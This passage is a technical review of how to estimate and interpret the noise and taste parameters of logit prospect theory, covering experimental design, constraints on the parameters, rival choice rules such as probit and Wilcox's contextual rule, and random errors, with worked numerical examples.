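In practice the values are not known, and near-indifferent pairs are the most informative about the break-even amount. When a researcher estimates the break-even amount and φ together from one gamble, the joint uncertainty is smallest with two sure amounts, one at which the person gambles 82 percent of the time and one at which they gamble 18 percent. In the example, these amounts are 21 and 59. A few pairs with an even more obvious answer are still worth including, because frequent errors on them suggest that the person is not paying attention or that the model of value is wrong.

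*A Model Guided Approach to Evoke Homogeneous Behavior* applies this idea to choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. According to the paper, earlier adaptive designs mostly offered choices near indifference, or compared hard choices with easy ones. Its method generates a choice for any predicted probability between 0 and 1, so researchers can sample the whole curve.

Repeating identical pairs measures inconsistency without any model of value. If a fitted model gives an option a probability of 0.60 and the person answers the same way all ten times, the model is probably wrong about that pair, since the chance of such a record is 0.6 percent. Without repeats, errors in the model of value can be mistaken for inconsistency in the person, because only a low φ can accommodate choices that the model ranks wrongly.

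Asking a person the same question many times does not replace asking different questions, because the answers determine only one choice probability, while α, γ, δ and φ are four unknowns. Repetition also cannot distinguish fluctuating tastes from errors, because both lead a person to change their answers.

### Adaptive designs

How informative a gamble is depends on the person's parameters, which the researcher does not know before the experiment. Researchers can address this with an adaptive design, in which they choose each question based on the person's previous answers. *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting* describes this method for choices between earlier and later rewards, but the method also works for gambles.

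The computer starts with a probability for every possible set of parameters. For each question it could present, it calculates how likely each answer would be under each set, and from this how much uncertainty about the parameters the answer would remove on average. It presents the question expected to remove the most uncertainty, updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule once the question is answered, and repeats.

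Suppose the two test sets are the only possibilities and are equally likely, so that identifying the correct one takes one bit of information. A choice between an even chance of 50 and a sure 30 would provide 0.0014 bits on average. A choice between a sure 400 and a gamble with a 25 percent chance of 800 and a 75 percent chance of 200 would provide 0.11 bits, about 80 times as much. If the person gambles, the probability of the low-exponent set rises from 50 to 71 percent. If they take the sure 400, it falls to 32 percent. The computer would then score all the questions again with the updated probabilities.

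An adaptive design is efficient only for the comparison it was built to make. In one simulation, a computer chose 30 pairs of gambles to distinguish expected utility theory from a model with Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function. The simulated person followed the second model but gave the opposite answer a quarter of the time. The probability assigned to the correct model rose unsteadily towards 1. But when the same 30 answers were used to compare five models, including both versions of Prelec's function, that probability rose only from 0.20 to 0.29.

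Adaptive designs also give each participant different gambles, so simple measures such as the share of gambles accepted cannot be compared between people. Giving everyone the same small set of gambles as well solves this problem.

### What common constraints assume

Researchers often reduce the number of parameters, whether or not they also improve the gambles. The most common constraint gives gains and losses the same exponent. It assumes that people become less sensitive to additional money at the same rate in both directions, so that a loss counts λ times as much as an equal gain at every stake. Walasek and Stewart impose it because λ would otherwise depend on the currency unit. If the exponents differ, the estimated λ will be a compromise between its values at the different stakes in the experiment.

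Another constraint is to use a one-parameter weighting function. In Prelec's version, this means setting δ to 1, which makes the curve cross the diagonal at 1/e. Because choices between simple gambles mainly identify the ratio δ/α, the exponent α must then change too. For someone with the high-exponent set, α would rise from 0.73 to about 0.83, and φ would fall from 0.30 to about 0.20 to keep choices at stakes of 50 equally responsive. Predictions for the even chance of 50 would hardly change. A researcher comparing this φ with an estimate from a two-parameter model would find it a third lower solely because of the constraint.

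Whether the constraint is realistic depends on the person. Researchers used an adaptive experiment to find which weighting function best fitted each participant. No single function was best for everyone, and the two that were most often best both had separate parameters for curvature and height.

A third constraint fixes the scale of value by dividing every outcome by the largest one. *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys* needed a common scale because its two monkeys gambled for up to 0.5 ml of water and its 126 people for up to $20. In both experiments, the outcomes were nothing, half the maximum and the maximum, so they became 0, 0.5 and 1. With this scale, φ is the stake-adjusted steepness at the largest stake, and the exponent determines only the value of the middle outcome.

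The researchers fitted a logit model with a power value function and Prelec's two-parameter weighting function to each person's choices and to each monkey's daily session. The exponents differed significantly, with people more risk averse than the monkeys, but the curvature of the weighting functions did not. The similar curvature is weak evidence that the species weight probabilities in the same way. People answered at most 180 questions, once each, while one monkey averaged 912 trials per session and the other 442, so the human estimates are less certain and a real difference could have been missed. Dividing by the largest outcome also makes $20 and half a millilitre of water equal by definition, so the estimates cannot show whether the money mattered more to the people than the water did to the monkeys.

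Researchers sometimes decide whether to impose a constraint by comparing how well the models fit after a penalty for each extra parameter. Cueva shows that penalising only the number of parameters can lead to the wrong model. In 10,000 simulations, an expected utility model with two parameters generated certainty equivalents for 50 lotteries. Two standard criteria, AIC and BIC, selected this model only 48 percent of the time. In the other cases they selected a model with linear utility and Prelec's two-parameter weighting function, which has the same number of parameters but can fit a much wider range of answers. A penalty based on the range of data each model can fit raised the success rate to 99 percent. When Cueva reanalysed real certainty equivalents with this penalty, simple models with probability weighting scored better than fuller versions of prospect theory.

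### Estimating the stake-adjusted steepness directly

A change of parameters can remove most of the correlation between the steepness φ and the exponent α without any assumption about the person. In *Psychological parameters have units*, Stewart, Scheibehenne and Pachur explain that the two are correlated because the units of φ depend on α. They call comparing the steepness of people with different risk aversion "meaningless and forbidden".

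The solution is to write every amount as a fraction of a typical stake x₀ and estimate the stake-adjusted steepness, κ = φ·x₀^α, instead of φ.

Taking logarithms of the definition gives ln φ = ln κ − α·ln x₀. If the errors in α and ln κ are uncorrelated, the covariance between ln φ and α is therefore

cov(ln φ, α) = −ln x₀ · var(α).

Suppose the typical stake is 50, and the standard errors are 0.10 for α and 0.20 for ln κ. The variance of ln φ is then 0.20² + (ln 50)²·0.10² = 0.193, and the correlation between ln φ and α is −0.89. That is close to the −0.92 in Scheibehenne and Pachur's fit. If the researcher recorded the same stakes in pence, the correlation would be −0.97.

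The new parameter adds no information. Every pair of α and κ corresponds to exactly one pair of α and φ with the same predictions, so the best fit, the likelihood and the standard error of α are unchanged. The area of the joint confidence region for α and the logarithm of the steepness also stays the same, because the change of parameters only shears the region. The reporting does improve, because separate intervals for α and κ now describe the uncertainty fairly well. Search programs also tend to work better when the parameters are less correlated.

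After fitting the usual model, a researcher can make α and ln κ uncorrelated by setting ln x₀ to −cov(ln φ, α)/var(α). Comparisons between people require the same x₀ for everyone. In a Bayesian model, the choice of parameters can also affect the estimates, because a prior that treats α and φ as independent differs from one that treats α and κ as independent.

### When the steepness is easier to estimate than the tastes

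Helzner describes a model in which the steepness can be estimated well even though the parameters behind the values cannot. The model uses subjective expected utility rather than prospect theory. The value of an option is its expected utility, which depends on how likely the person believes each outcome is under that option and on the person's utility for each outcome. Utilities run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and the sensitivity parameter in the model's logit rule corresponds to φ.

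The main simulation had three possible outcomes and 15 options, each described by five features that determined the beliefs about it. Helzner generated 50 sets of choices with known parameters and fitted the model to each. The sensitivity estimates followed the true values closely, except that very high values came out too low, and 45 of the 50 nominal 90 percent intervals contained the true sensitivity. The intervals for beliefs and utilities were wide, and the errors in the two were correlated.

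Beliefs and utilities are hard to separate because a change in one can offset a change in the other. Suppose someone gives an option a 30 percent chance of the best outcome and a 40 percent chance of a middle outcome with a utility of 0.5. Its expected utility is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. With the same chance of the best outcome, a 25 percent chance of a middle outcome with a utility of 0.8 would give the same result. The choices can determine the expected utilities, and therefore the sensitivity, without determining which combination of beliefs and utilities produced them. Helzner notes that the sensitivity could in principle also have traded off against the spread of expected utilities, and that its good recovery depends on the design and the prior.

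In theory, adding choices with stated probabilities should help, because beliefs play no part in them. Helzner proves that such choices identify the utilities and the sensitivity if the lotteries are varied enough. Helzner also simulated 100 experiments, comparing 50 choices without stated probabilities with a mixture of 25 choices with them and 25 without. The mixture narrowed the intervals for the utilities by only 0.8 percent (90 percent interval 0.6 to 1.2) and did not measurably reduce the errors. It did not improve the sensitivity estimate either, whose error was 8.1 percent larger (interval from 22.0 percent larger to 6.8 percent smaller).

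Collecting more choices was much more effective. Going from 25 to 50 choices without stated probabilities reduced the error in the sensitivity by 27.1 percent, close to the 29 percent expected if errors shrink with the square root of the number of choices. The type of question may still matter, because the lotteries in Helzner's simulation were not chosen to be informative about utilities. Helzner suggests a better kind for future work, such as a choice between a certain middle outcome and an even chance of the best and the worst. But even when a design has been proved to identify a parameter, 25 choices may be too few to measure it accurately.

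Helzner also applied the model to two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both chose between insurance claims to investigate and between gambles on urns, with each task run at five sampling temperatures. GPT-4o's estimated sensitivity fell as the temperature rose in both tasks, while the results for Claude were inconclusive.

The steepness is harder to separate from the other parameters in prospect theory than in Helzner's model, because prospect theory's exponent changes the scale of value as well as the tastes. Dividing outcomes by the largest one, or estimating κ, brings prospect theory closer to Helzner's fixed scale from 0 to 1.

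### A procedure for a new study

A researcher can find most of these problems before recruiting anyone. The simplest check doesn't require simulating choices. Sloman and colleagues recommend calculating how much each parameter affects the predicted probabilities, over the range of values participants might plausibly have. If two very different sets of parameters give nearly the same predictions for every gamble, the gambles need to change.

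The next step is to simulate choices from many known sets of parameters, using the planned gambles and number of repetitions, and then estimate the parameters with the program intended for the real data. Some simulated people should choose almost at random, and others should be almost perfectly consistent. Some should also break the model's assumptions, for example by having fluctuating tastes. A recovery test that uses the same model to generate and fit the choices cannot reveal the bias that Bhatia and Loomes found in such cases, because that bias almost disappeared when the fitted model allowed for the fluctuation.

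The researcher then compares the estimates with the true values, both one parameter at a time and jointly, because separate checks can miss serious problems. In Helzner's model, a standard calibration test with 999 simulated data sets showed no problem with the intervals for beliefs or for utilities, although the choices could barely distinguish beliefs from utilities. Plotting the estimates of φ against those of α, and of λ against any bias term, shows such trade-offs. It is also worth checking the quantities that the study will report, such as κ, the break-even amounts or the difference between two groups. These may be much more precise than the individual parameters, as the share of accepted gambles was in Walasek and Stewart's simulations.

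If the simulated estimates are too uncertain, the researcher can widen the stakes, add positive lower outcomes or plan more choices, and then run the simulation again. If a constraint is still necessary, the researcher can simulate people who violate it to see how far the other estimates move. Data collection can begin once the simulated estimates are precise enough to answer the study's question and the researcher has fixed the gambles, the constraints and the rule for excluding uninformative estimates.

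## Is the logit rule right, and is one steepness enough for every choice?

The estimates in the previous sections assume that the log-odds of a choice depend only on the difference between the two prospect values, and that the same φ applies to every pair of options. Some rival choice rules drop one or both assumptions, and several of them predict people's choices at least as well.

### The rivals of the logit rule

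Under the constant-error rule, a person chooses the higher-valued option with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε, regardless of how much the two values differ.

The probit rule keeps the value difference D but replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal distribution N:

P(A) = N(D/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

The ratio rule comes from Luce's work, like the logit rule, and also satisfies the choice axiom. But it makes an option's strength V^η instead of exp(φV), so that

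P(A) = V(A)^η / (V(A)^η + V(B)^η).

The log-odds are then η times the logarithm of V(A)/V(B). Stott considers this the most psychologically motivated of the rules because it agrees with Weber's law, a finding that people notice relative rather than absolute differences. The rule works only if both gambles have positive values.

Random preference models assume that a person's tastes vary randomly from choice to choice. Wilcox (2007), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, describes each person as having an urn full of parameter sets. For every choice, the person draws one set, calculates both options' values without error, chooses the option with the higher value and returns the set to the urn.

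The table below compares the rules using the earlier parameters (α = 0.73, γ = 0.65, δ = 0.88). The noise in each rule is set so that a person chooses a 50% chance of 100 over a sure 30 with probability 0.68, as under the logit rule with φ = 0.30.

| Choice rule | Even chance of 100, or a sure 30 | Even chance of 1,000, or a sure 300 | Even chance of 100, or a sure 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
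| Probit | 0.68 | 0.99 | Below 0.01 |
| Ratio | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Constant error | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Random preferences | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |

Multiplying every amount by ten multiplies the value difference by 5.4 but leaves the ratio and ranking of the values unchanged. Therefore, only the logit and probit rules predict that people choose more decisively when all the stakes rise together.

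In the last column, the gamble can never pay more than the sure 100. The random-preference model predicts that nobody takes it, because every parameter set in the urn ranks the sure 100 higher. The constant-error rule predicts mistakes in a third of choices, as many as in the much harder choice against a sure 30. People's reversal rates differ between questions, which contradicts the constant-error rule.

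The choice rule also affects what an experiment can identify. With the ratio rule, choices between gambles that pay either a prize or nothing identify only the products η·α and η·δ. Varying the stakes helps to separate η from the tastes under the logit rule, but not under the ratio rule. The experiment would instead need gambles with a positive lower outcome.

### Stott's comparison of 256 models

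Stott also tested three of the rival choice rules. The best-ranked model combined a power value function, Prelec's one-parameter weighting function and the logit rule. The 96 participants, recruited at the University of Warwick, each made 90 choices between two-outcome gambles. The prizes were £0, £2,500, £5,000, £10,000, £20,000 and £40,000, chosen to resemble the stakes in decisions about jobs, homes and savings. The computer then played one randomly selected choice for real money, with the prizes scaled down so that the largest was £5.

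Stott combined eight value functions, eight weighting functions and four choice rules, then fitted and ranked all 256 models separately for each person. Random preferences were not among the four rules. The ranking used AIC, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The table shows the average rank of the models that used each rule, where a lower number is better. The last column includes only value and weighting functions that performed better than average.

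| Choice rule | Average rank, all models | Average rank, better functions only |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 107.4 | 74.0 |
| Logit | 116.9 | 76.0 |
| Probit | 119.8 | 80.3 |
| Constant error | 169.1 | Excluded |

The ratio rule did best on average, but the best single combination used the logit rule and had an average rank of 48.9. The runner-up, which combined a logarithmic value function with the ratio rule, had an average rank of 53.3. The runner-up and five other models did not differ significantly from the best combination.

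Among the better functions, the choice rule had no significant overall effect on rank, but it interacted significantly with the value function, so how well a choice rule fits depends on the value function paired with it. Stott's experiment therefore gives good evidence against constant error but much weaker evidence for logit over the ratio rule.

The median exponent in the experiment was only 0.19, while the earlier estimates that Stott lists range from 0.21 to 0.89. Stott suggests that the large prizes, the real payments or the new set of questions may have contributed. The exponent may also be low partly because Stott estimated it together with a two-parameter weighting function, which came out unusually high and gave an even chance a weight of 0.58. With these median values, an even chance of winning £40,000 is worth about £2,300. At the average height in earlier studies, the weight would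 be 0.39, and an exponent of 0.33 would give the same £2,300. Stott chose the questions to reduce such trade-offs between the estimates, but the low exponent and the high weighting function still have offsetting effects on the value of a gamble.

### When a more risk-averse person is predicted to gamble more

Researchers usually read a lower exponent α as greater risk aversion, so a person with a lower α should take the riskier option less often. Wilcox objects to the logit rule because it does not guarantee this, even if φ is the same for everyone.

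Take a choice between a sure 40 and a gamble with even chances of 90 or 10, and leave out probability weighting. With φ = 10, the predictions are these:

| α | Sure amount worth as much as the gamble | Value difference | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 40.0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 35.8 | −0.098 | 0.27 |
| 0.20 | 33.8 | −0.069 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 30.9 | −0.015 | 0.46 |

The second column falls steadily, so each person in the table is more risk averse than the one above. The predicted share of gambles falls to a minimum of 26 percent at an exponent of about 0.34, then rises back towards one half, because a very low exponent brings all the values close together. With α = 0.05, winning 90 has a value of 1.25 and winning 10 a value of 1.12. The person clearly prefers the sure 40, but the difference in value is so small that the noise makes the choice almost random.

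The reversal can also mislead a researcher who estimates α from choices. If φ is known to be 10 and a person gambles a third of the time, α values of 0.20 and 0.44 fit equally well. Other gambles can help decide between them, but the share of risky choices alone is not a reliable guide to α. Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester made a similar objection in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (2018) and showed that random preferences avoid the problem.

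In the example, a person with random preferences takes the gamble whenever the exponent they draw is above 0.5, so lowering the average exponent always lowers the share of gambles. If the draws are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, the person gambles 50 percent of the time when the average is 0.5, 16 percent when it is 0.3 and 7 percent when it is 0.2.

Rescaling the values in the logit rule does not solve the problem. If the value function is x^α/α, the value differences at the last three exponents are −0.33, −0.35 and −0.31, so the difference still shrinks in size at the last exponent. Dividing all values by the value of 90, the largest prize, gives differences of −0.025, −0.028 and −0.012. People with the same stake-adjusted steepness at 90 therefore show the same reversal as people with the same φ.

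φ varies between people, and those with lower exponents might have a higher φ that compensates. Wilcox checked this with John Hey's data on 53 people who each made 500 choices. The logarithm of the estimated steepness rose almost linearly as the exponent fell, with about the slope we would expect if everyone had a similar stake-adjusted steepness at £69. Some of this pattern may come from the trade-off between the two estimates rather than from real differences between people. Even if the whole pattern is real, it was only just strong enough to prevent reversals in that experiment, where prizes ranged from nothing to £150. If the lowest prize had been £100, the reversals would have returned.

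### Dividing by the range of values

Wilcox proposes a contextual rule, which divides the value difference by the range of values in the pair:

log-odds = φ_c · (V(A) − V(B)) / (v(best) − v(worst)).

The best and worst outcomes are the highest and lowest amounts that either option can pay, and φ_c is the contextual steepness. The idea comes partly from perception experiments, in which people confused the same tones more often when the full set of tones covered a wider range. Wilcox assumes that noise in comparing gambles likewise grows in proportion to the range of values they offer.

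In the example, the range is 90^α − 10^α. Dividing the value difference by this range gives −0.053, −0.079 and −0.118 at exponents of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, so the reversal disappears. With a contextual steepness of 10, the probability of gambling falls from 0.50 to 0.37, 0.31 and 0.23 at those exponents.

The rule works because it puts the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1. An even chance of the two is then worth 0.5, whatever the exponent. On this scale, the value of the sure 40 rises from 0.50 to 0.62 as α falls from 0.50 to 0.05 and the value curve bends more. Wilcox proves more generally that if two gambles have the same expected value and the same three possible outcomes, and people have the same weighting function and contextual steepness, a more risk-averse person is always more likely to choose the safer gamble.

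With a power value function, both the contextual rule and the ratio rule predict that multiplying all amounts by ten leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

### Does the contextual rule predict better?

Wilcox tested the rules on data from Hey and Orme's experiment, in which 80 people chose between gambles with prizes of £0, £10, £20 and £30. The gambles came in sets that used the same probabilities with different prizes. Wilcox fitted the models to two sets that included a £0 prize, then used the fitted models to predict choices in a third set, with prizes of £10, £20 and £30. This was a demanding test because people took the safer gamble 76 percent of the time in the first two sets but only 38 percent of the time in the third.

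The log-likelihoods below are for models with probability weighting. Higher (less negative) numbers mean a better fit. The first column of figures comes from fitting all three sets.

| Choice rule | Fit to all three sets | Prediction of the third set |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | −5,190 | −2,281 |
| Logit | −5,208 | −2,395 |
| Random preferences | −5,218 | −2,336 |
| Ratio | −5,306 | −2,450 |

The contextual rule's advantage over logit was not significant when both models were fitted to all the choices (p = 0.19), but it was clear in the prediction test (p = 0.0005). Replacing logit with the contextual rule improved the prediction by 113 points. Adding probability weighting to expected utility improved it by at most 21 points, and made it worse in models with the ratio rule. The choice of noise model therefore mattered more than probability weighting for predicting choices between new amounts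 of money.

The improvement per choice is still modest. In the third set, which contained 4,000 choices, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual choices rose from 0.55 to 0.57. The ratio rule, which had done well in Stott's experiment, came last.

*Parametric preference functionals under risk in the gain domain* (Balcombe and Fraser, 2015) provides a second test by reanalysing Stott's data with 549 models, using a sample of 90 people. It compares the models by marginal likelihood, the likelihood averaged over all parameter values the prior allows. This measure penalises models that fit well at only a few of those values.

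They tried three ways of measuring the advantage of one gamble over another: the plain value difference, the contextual version, and the difference between the gambles' certainty equivalents in money. The data favoured the contextual version over the plain difference by a factor of about 56 when everyone had the same model but their own parameter values, and by a factor of about 1,000 when the whole group shared one set of parameters. The certainty equivalents did far worse in both cases.

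Of the three measures, those that grow least with the stakes fit best. If all the stakes rise by a factor of 16, the ratio of Stott's largest prize to the smallest positive one, the certainty-equivalent difference also rises by a factor of 16. With an exponent of 0.2, the plain value difference rises by a factor of only 1.7, and the contextual difference does not change. With such a low exponent, the plain and contextual rules make similar predictions, which may be why the difference in fit between them is small.

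Stott's low exponent must have a cause other than the logit rule's growing response to stakes, perhaps the questions or how the participants answered them. A low α does stop the logit rule from predicting near-certain choices at high stakes. But Balcombe and Fraser also estimated a low group exponent, 0.197, in a model with the contextual rule, whose response does not grow with stakes.

The best rule varied from person to person. The plain value difference was part of the best model for 42 people, the contextual version for 23 and certainty equivalents for 20. The remaining five were best described by a rule of thumb that does not trade off probabilities against payoffs. The logistic curve was best for the group as a whole but for only two individuals, while constant error was best for 19. When each person had their own parameters, probit and a new curve based on the beta distribution, which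 limits the noise, did better than logit. Logit probably did well for the group because pooling people with different tastes produces more surprising choices than a normal distribution allows.

The choice of rule can also change the estimated tastes. Drichoutis and Lusk (2012), in *Judging statistical models of individual decision making under risk*, fitted several models to 20 choices from each of 84 students. Their "Luce" error is the logit rule, not the ratio rule, and their "Fechner" error is probit. The contextual versions always fitted better than the plain ones. Across all the models, the exponent ranged from 0.31 (strongly risk averse) to 1.63 (risk seeking).

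However, some models that fit better gave implausible estimates of people's tastes. In the contextual models with probability weighting, the estimates implied that people practically ignored any chance below 20 percent. The experiment varied payoffs and probabilities too little to separate the parameters well, so very different tastes could produce similar predicted choices.

### Mistakes when one option is plainly better

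People sometimes press the wrong key or misread a question, even when the answer is obvious. The logit rule has no separate term for such slips, so a mistake on an easy question counts as strong evidence of a low φ.

Suppose a person chooses an even chance of 100 over a sure 30 nine times out of ten, and a sure 100 over the same gamble ten times out of ten. With the prospect values fixed as before, the estimate of φ is 0.90. If the person takes the gamble over the sure 100 just once by mistake, the estimate falls to 0.20. With φ at 0.20, the model predicts that the person will choose the gamble over a sure 30 only 62 percent of the time, although they chose it nine times out of ten.

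Researchers can prevent this by adding a tremble, a small probability ω that the person answers at random:

P(A) = (1 − ω) · P_logit(A) + ω/2.

With ω = 0.04, the person picks the worse option at least 2 percent of the time, even when one option is obviously better. A single mistake is then unsurprising, and the estimate of φ in the example is 0.98.

A low φ produces errors mostly near indifference, while a tremble adds errors everywhere, so an experiment needs some questions with obvious answers to tell them apart. Wilcox estimated a tremble of 4.5 percent in Hey and Orme's data, using expected utility with the logit rule. He used a single tremble for the whole group because estimating one for each person made the other estimates noisier, and Hey's larger data set gave no evidence that the tremble varied between people.

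Trembles can become rarer with practice. Graham Loomes, Peter Moffatt and Robert Sugden added a tremble to a probit model and found that the combination fitted better than either part alone. Stott reports that trembles produced a reversal rate of 11.1 percent at the start of the experiment but only 1.4 percent at the end. A steepness estimated from the whole session would mix early slips with more careful later answers unless the model included a tremble that declines over time.

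### Noise that varies between gains and losses

Using a single φ also means assuming that people choose equally consistently among gains, losses and mixed gambles. Balcombe and Fraser (2025) relaxed this assumption in *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical bayesian methods*, using data from 143 students who each made 100 choices between a gamble and a sure amount. In their fullest model, the average φ was 0.79 for gains, 0.48 for losses and 0.60 for mixed gambles. They conclude that choices between gains are more predictable, perhaps because people find them easier.

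The raw figures exaggerate the difference, because the model also has separate exponents for gains (0.74) and losses (0.98). At a stake of £20, the largest amount in the low-payoff version of the experiment, the stake-adjusted steepness is 7.2 for gains and 5.3 for losses, including the factor λ. At £50, the largest amount in the high-payoff version, it is 14.3 and 13.0. The gap between gains and losses is therefore fairly clear at low stakes but small at the highest ones. (These figures leave out the model's corrections for small payoffs and for sure amounts.)

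All four models that Balcombe and Fraser compared had separate steepness parameters, so the study does not show how much worse a single φ would have fitted. But separate parameters also let the model account for greater consistency in choices among losses without raising λ.

### Noise that depends on the difficulty of the comparison

Even within gains, one pair of options can be harder to compare than another with the same value difference. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, argue that a comparison is hard when each option is better in some respects and worse in others. Their model divides the value difference by a measure of how dissimilar the options are. To compute this measure for two gambles, they line up each gamble's outcomes from worst to best and average the absolute differences in value between the matched outcomes.

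The following example compares three alternatives to a gamble with even chances of 90 or 10. Value is proportional to money and there is no probability weighting, so the gamble is worth 10 more than each alternative.

| Alternative | Value difference | Dissimilarity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sure 40 | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |
| Even chances of 60 or 20 | 10 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Even chances of 80 or 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

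If the alternative is the sure 40, the person must weigh getting 30 less in the bad case against getting 50 more in the good case. If the alternative is even chances of 80 or 0, the first gamble pays 10 more in both cases, so there is nothing to weigh. A logit model with φ = 0.10 gives the better gamble a probability of 0.73 in all three choices. A simple version of Shubatt and Yang's model gives 0.62, 0.74 and 0.98, assuming that people choose the better gamble 98 percent of the time when there is no trade-off and that this probability falls in a straight line to 0.5 at indifference.

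The contextual rule does not capture this difference. The range of values is 80 in the first two choices and 90 in the third, so the rule treats the easiest choice as slightly harder than the others. Wilcox handles such pairs separately, by assuming that people choose the worse gamble only when they tremble. By contrast, in the earlier choice between a sure 40 and even chances of 90 or 10, Shubatt and Yang's measure of dissimilarity is half the range of values, whatever the exponent, so their model also removes the reversal there.

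Shubatt and Yang tested whether choices are noisier when trade-offs are harder, using large sets of choices between gambles, between payments at different times and between goods with several features. When a question was repeated, people were 15 percentage points more likely to change their answer if its trade-offs were the most difficult than if they were the easiest. They also took longer over difficult questions and were less sure of their answers. Closeness to indifference and differences between people could not fully explain these results. Adding noise that depends on the difficulty of the trade-off improved the predictions of leading models of choice between gambles and over time by 10 to 22 percent.

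If noise depends on difficulty, an estimate of φ depends partly on the questions asked. The same person would have a higher estimated φ in an experiment full of similar gambles than in one that mostly offers a choice between a gamble and a sure amount. Comparing φ between two studies is then risky even if both use the same value function, stakes and unit of money.

### Noise that looks like a preference

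Bhatia and Loomes found in simulations that when preferences vary randomly but the fitted model assumes they are constant, some of the noise can appear as a preference.

A simple example reproduces their result for probability weighting. Suppose δ is 1, and γ is 0.5 on half of all occasions and 1.5 on the other half. The average γ is 1, the value at which people weight probabilities correctly. But the weight of a 1 percent chance is 11.7 percent when γ is 0.5 and almost zero when γ is 1.5, so it averages about 6 percent. The weight of a 90 percent chance averages 84 percent. The averages overweight the small probability and underweight the large one, as in the typical inverted S, although the person has no systematic tendency to do either. This happens because a weight can rise far above 1 percent but cannot fall below zero.

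Fluctuation in the exponent α has a similar effect. Suppose α is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and a person without probability weighting chooses between an even chance of 100 and a sure amount. They gamble half the time when the sure amount is 50. Lowering it to 40 raises the share of gambles by 24 percentage points, but raising it to 60 lowers the share by 36. A logit model with a constant exponent of 1 would predict equal changes. Fitting the lower overall share of gambles pushes the estimated exponent below 1, so the person looks risk averse.

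Because the noise acts before the person compares the values, the fitted model has to let tastes themselves vary to correct these errors. A different curve for the noise, such as probit, would not correct them. Letting tastes vary requires an assumption about how they vary, and the calculations can be difficult. Wilcox left out a quarter of Hey and Orme's choices because he found no practical way to apply random preferences with probability weighting to all four sets of prizes.

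### When plain logit is good enough

Despite these objections, the plain logit rule is still a good choice for many purposes. It handles gains, losses and mixed gambles with one formula and only one noise parameter. It was part of the best combination in Stott's experiment, and it fitted Hey and Orme's data nearly as well as the contextual rule when Wilcox used all the choices to estimate the parameters. No rival has consistently performed best. The ratio rule did well in one of these experiments and badly in the other, and the contextual rule has no special provision for options that are plainly better.

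The logit and contextual rules are also equivalent in experiments where every pair has the same best and worst outcomes. The range of values is then constant for a given person, and the contextual steepness is φ multiplied by that range. Fitting either rule to that person's choices gives the same predictions and the same estimates of taste. Converting φ to the contextual steepness makes it easier to compare people with different exponents.

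The plain rule is least reliable for predicting choices at new stakes or ranking people by risk aversion. A researcher doing either can also fit the contextual rule and check whether the conclusions change. A small tremble shared by the whole group is also worth adding if the experiment includes questions with obvious answers. Separate steepness parameters for gains, losses or difficult comparisons make sense only if there are enough choices of each kind to estimate them.

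## Does a high steepness show conviction?

In the logit model, φ describes only how closely choices follow the fitted values. People may follow them closely because they feel sure, because they take their time, or because the model of value happens to suit them. In their experiment, Kovalenko and colleagues found that people who usually chose with the majority had a higher φ than the rest. They interpreted this as "a higher degree of conviction in their own choice", but the other two explanations are also possible.

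### Two groups with different steepness

Kovalenko and colleagues fitted a mixture of two normal distributions to the participants' rates of agreement with the majority. This divided the 142 people into a "majoritarian" group of 103 and a "contrarian" group of 39. The name "contrarian" is slightly misleading, because even this group agreed with the majority more than half the time.

The researchers then fitted logit prospect theory to each group as if it were one person. The last three rows of the table follow from their estimates.

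| | Majoritarian (103 people) | Contrarian (39 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with the majority | 76% | 61% |
| Steepness φ | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Exponent α | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Curvature of the weighting function, γ | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Stake-adjusted steepness at 50 | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| Probability of taking an even chance of 100 over a sure 30 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Probability of taking an even chance of 100 over a sure 100 | 0.003 | 0.11 |

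Adjusting for stakes reduces the fivefold gap in φ to threefold. In the choice against a sure 30, the model predicts almost the same behaviour from both groups. Its predictions for the two groups differ much more when the answer is obvious, as in the choice against a sure 100.

The gap between the groups also depends on whether amounts or probabilities change. Raising a sure amount from 50 to 55 adds 0.49 to the log-odds of choosing it in the majoritarian group and 0.20 in the contrarian group, a ratio of about 2.5. Raising the chance of winning 50 from 10 to 90 percent adds 4.3 in the majoritarian group and 0.9 in the contrarian group, a ratio of nearly five, because the contrarian group also has a flatter weighting function. A general lack of conviction would not explain why the contrarian group responds so weakly to probabilities in particular.

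### Why agreement with the majority is a poor test

Sorting people by agreement with the majority partly sorts them by φ. Someone who tosses a coin for every answer agrees with the majority half the time on average. Of two people who share the majority's tastes, the one who answers more randomly will agree with it less often and is more likely to end up in the contrarian group. The contrarian group's lower φ is therefore unsurprising.

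People with unusual tastes also agree less often, however consistent they are, so pooling them lowers the group's φ further. A low φ in this group could therefore come from 39 hesitant people, 39 people with firm but different tastes, or a mixture.

Reversals could help to separate these possibilities, because people with firm tastes rarely change their answers. Kovalenko and colleagues give reversal rates of about 0.26 for the majoritarian group and 0.50 for the contrarian group, which seems to support their reading. But these rates are predictions, not counts of changed answers. They come from a model in which, if a share p of all participants choose the more popular option, the two groups choose it with probabilities

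p₁ = p + 0.6·p·(1 − p) and p₂ = p − 1.6·p·(1 − p).

On average, p₁ is about 0.85 and p₂ about 0.49. Inserting these averages into 2p(1 − p) gives the two reversal rates.

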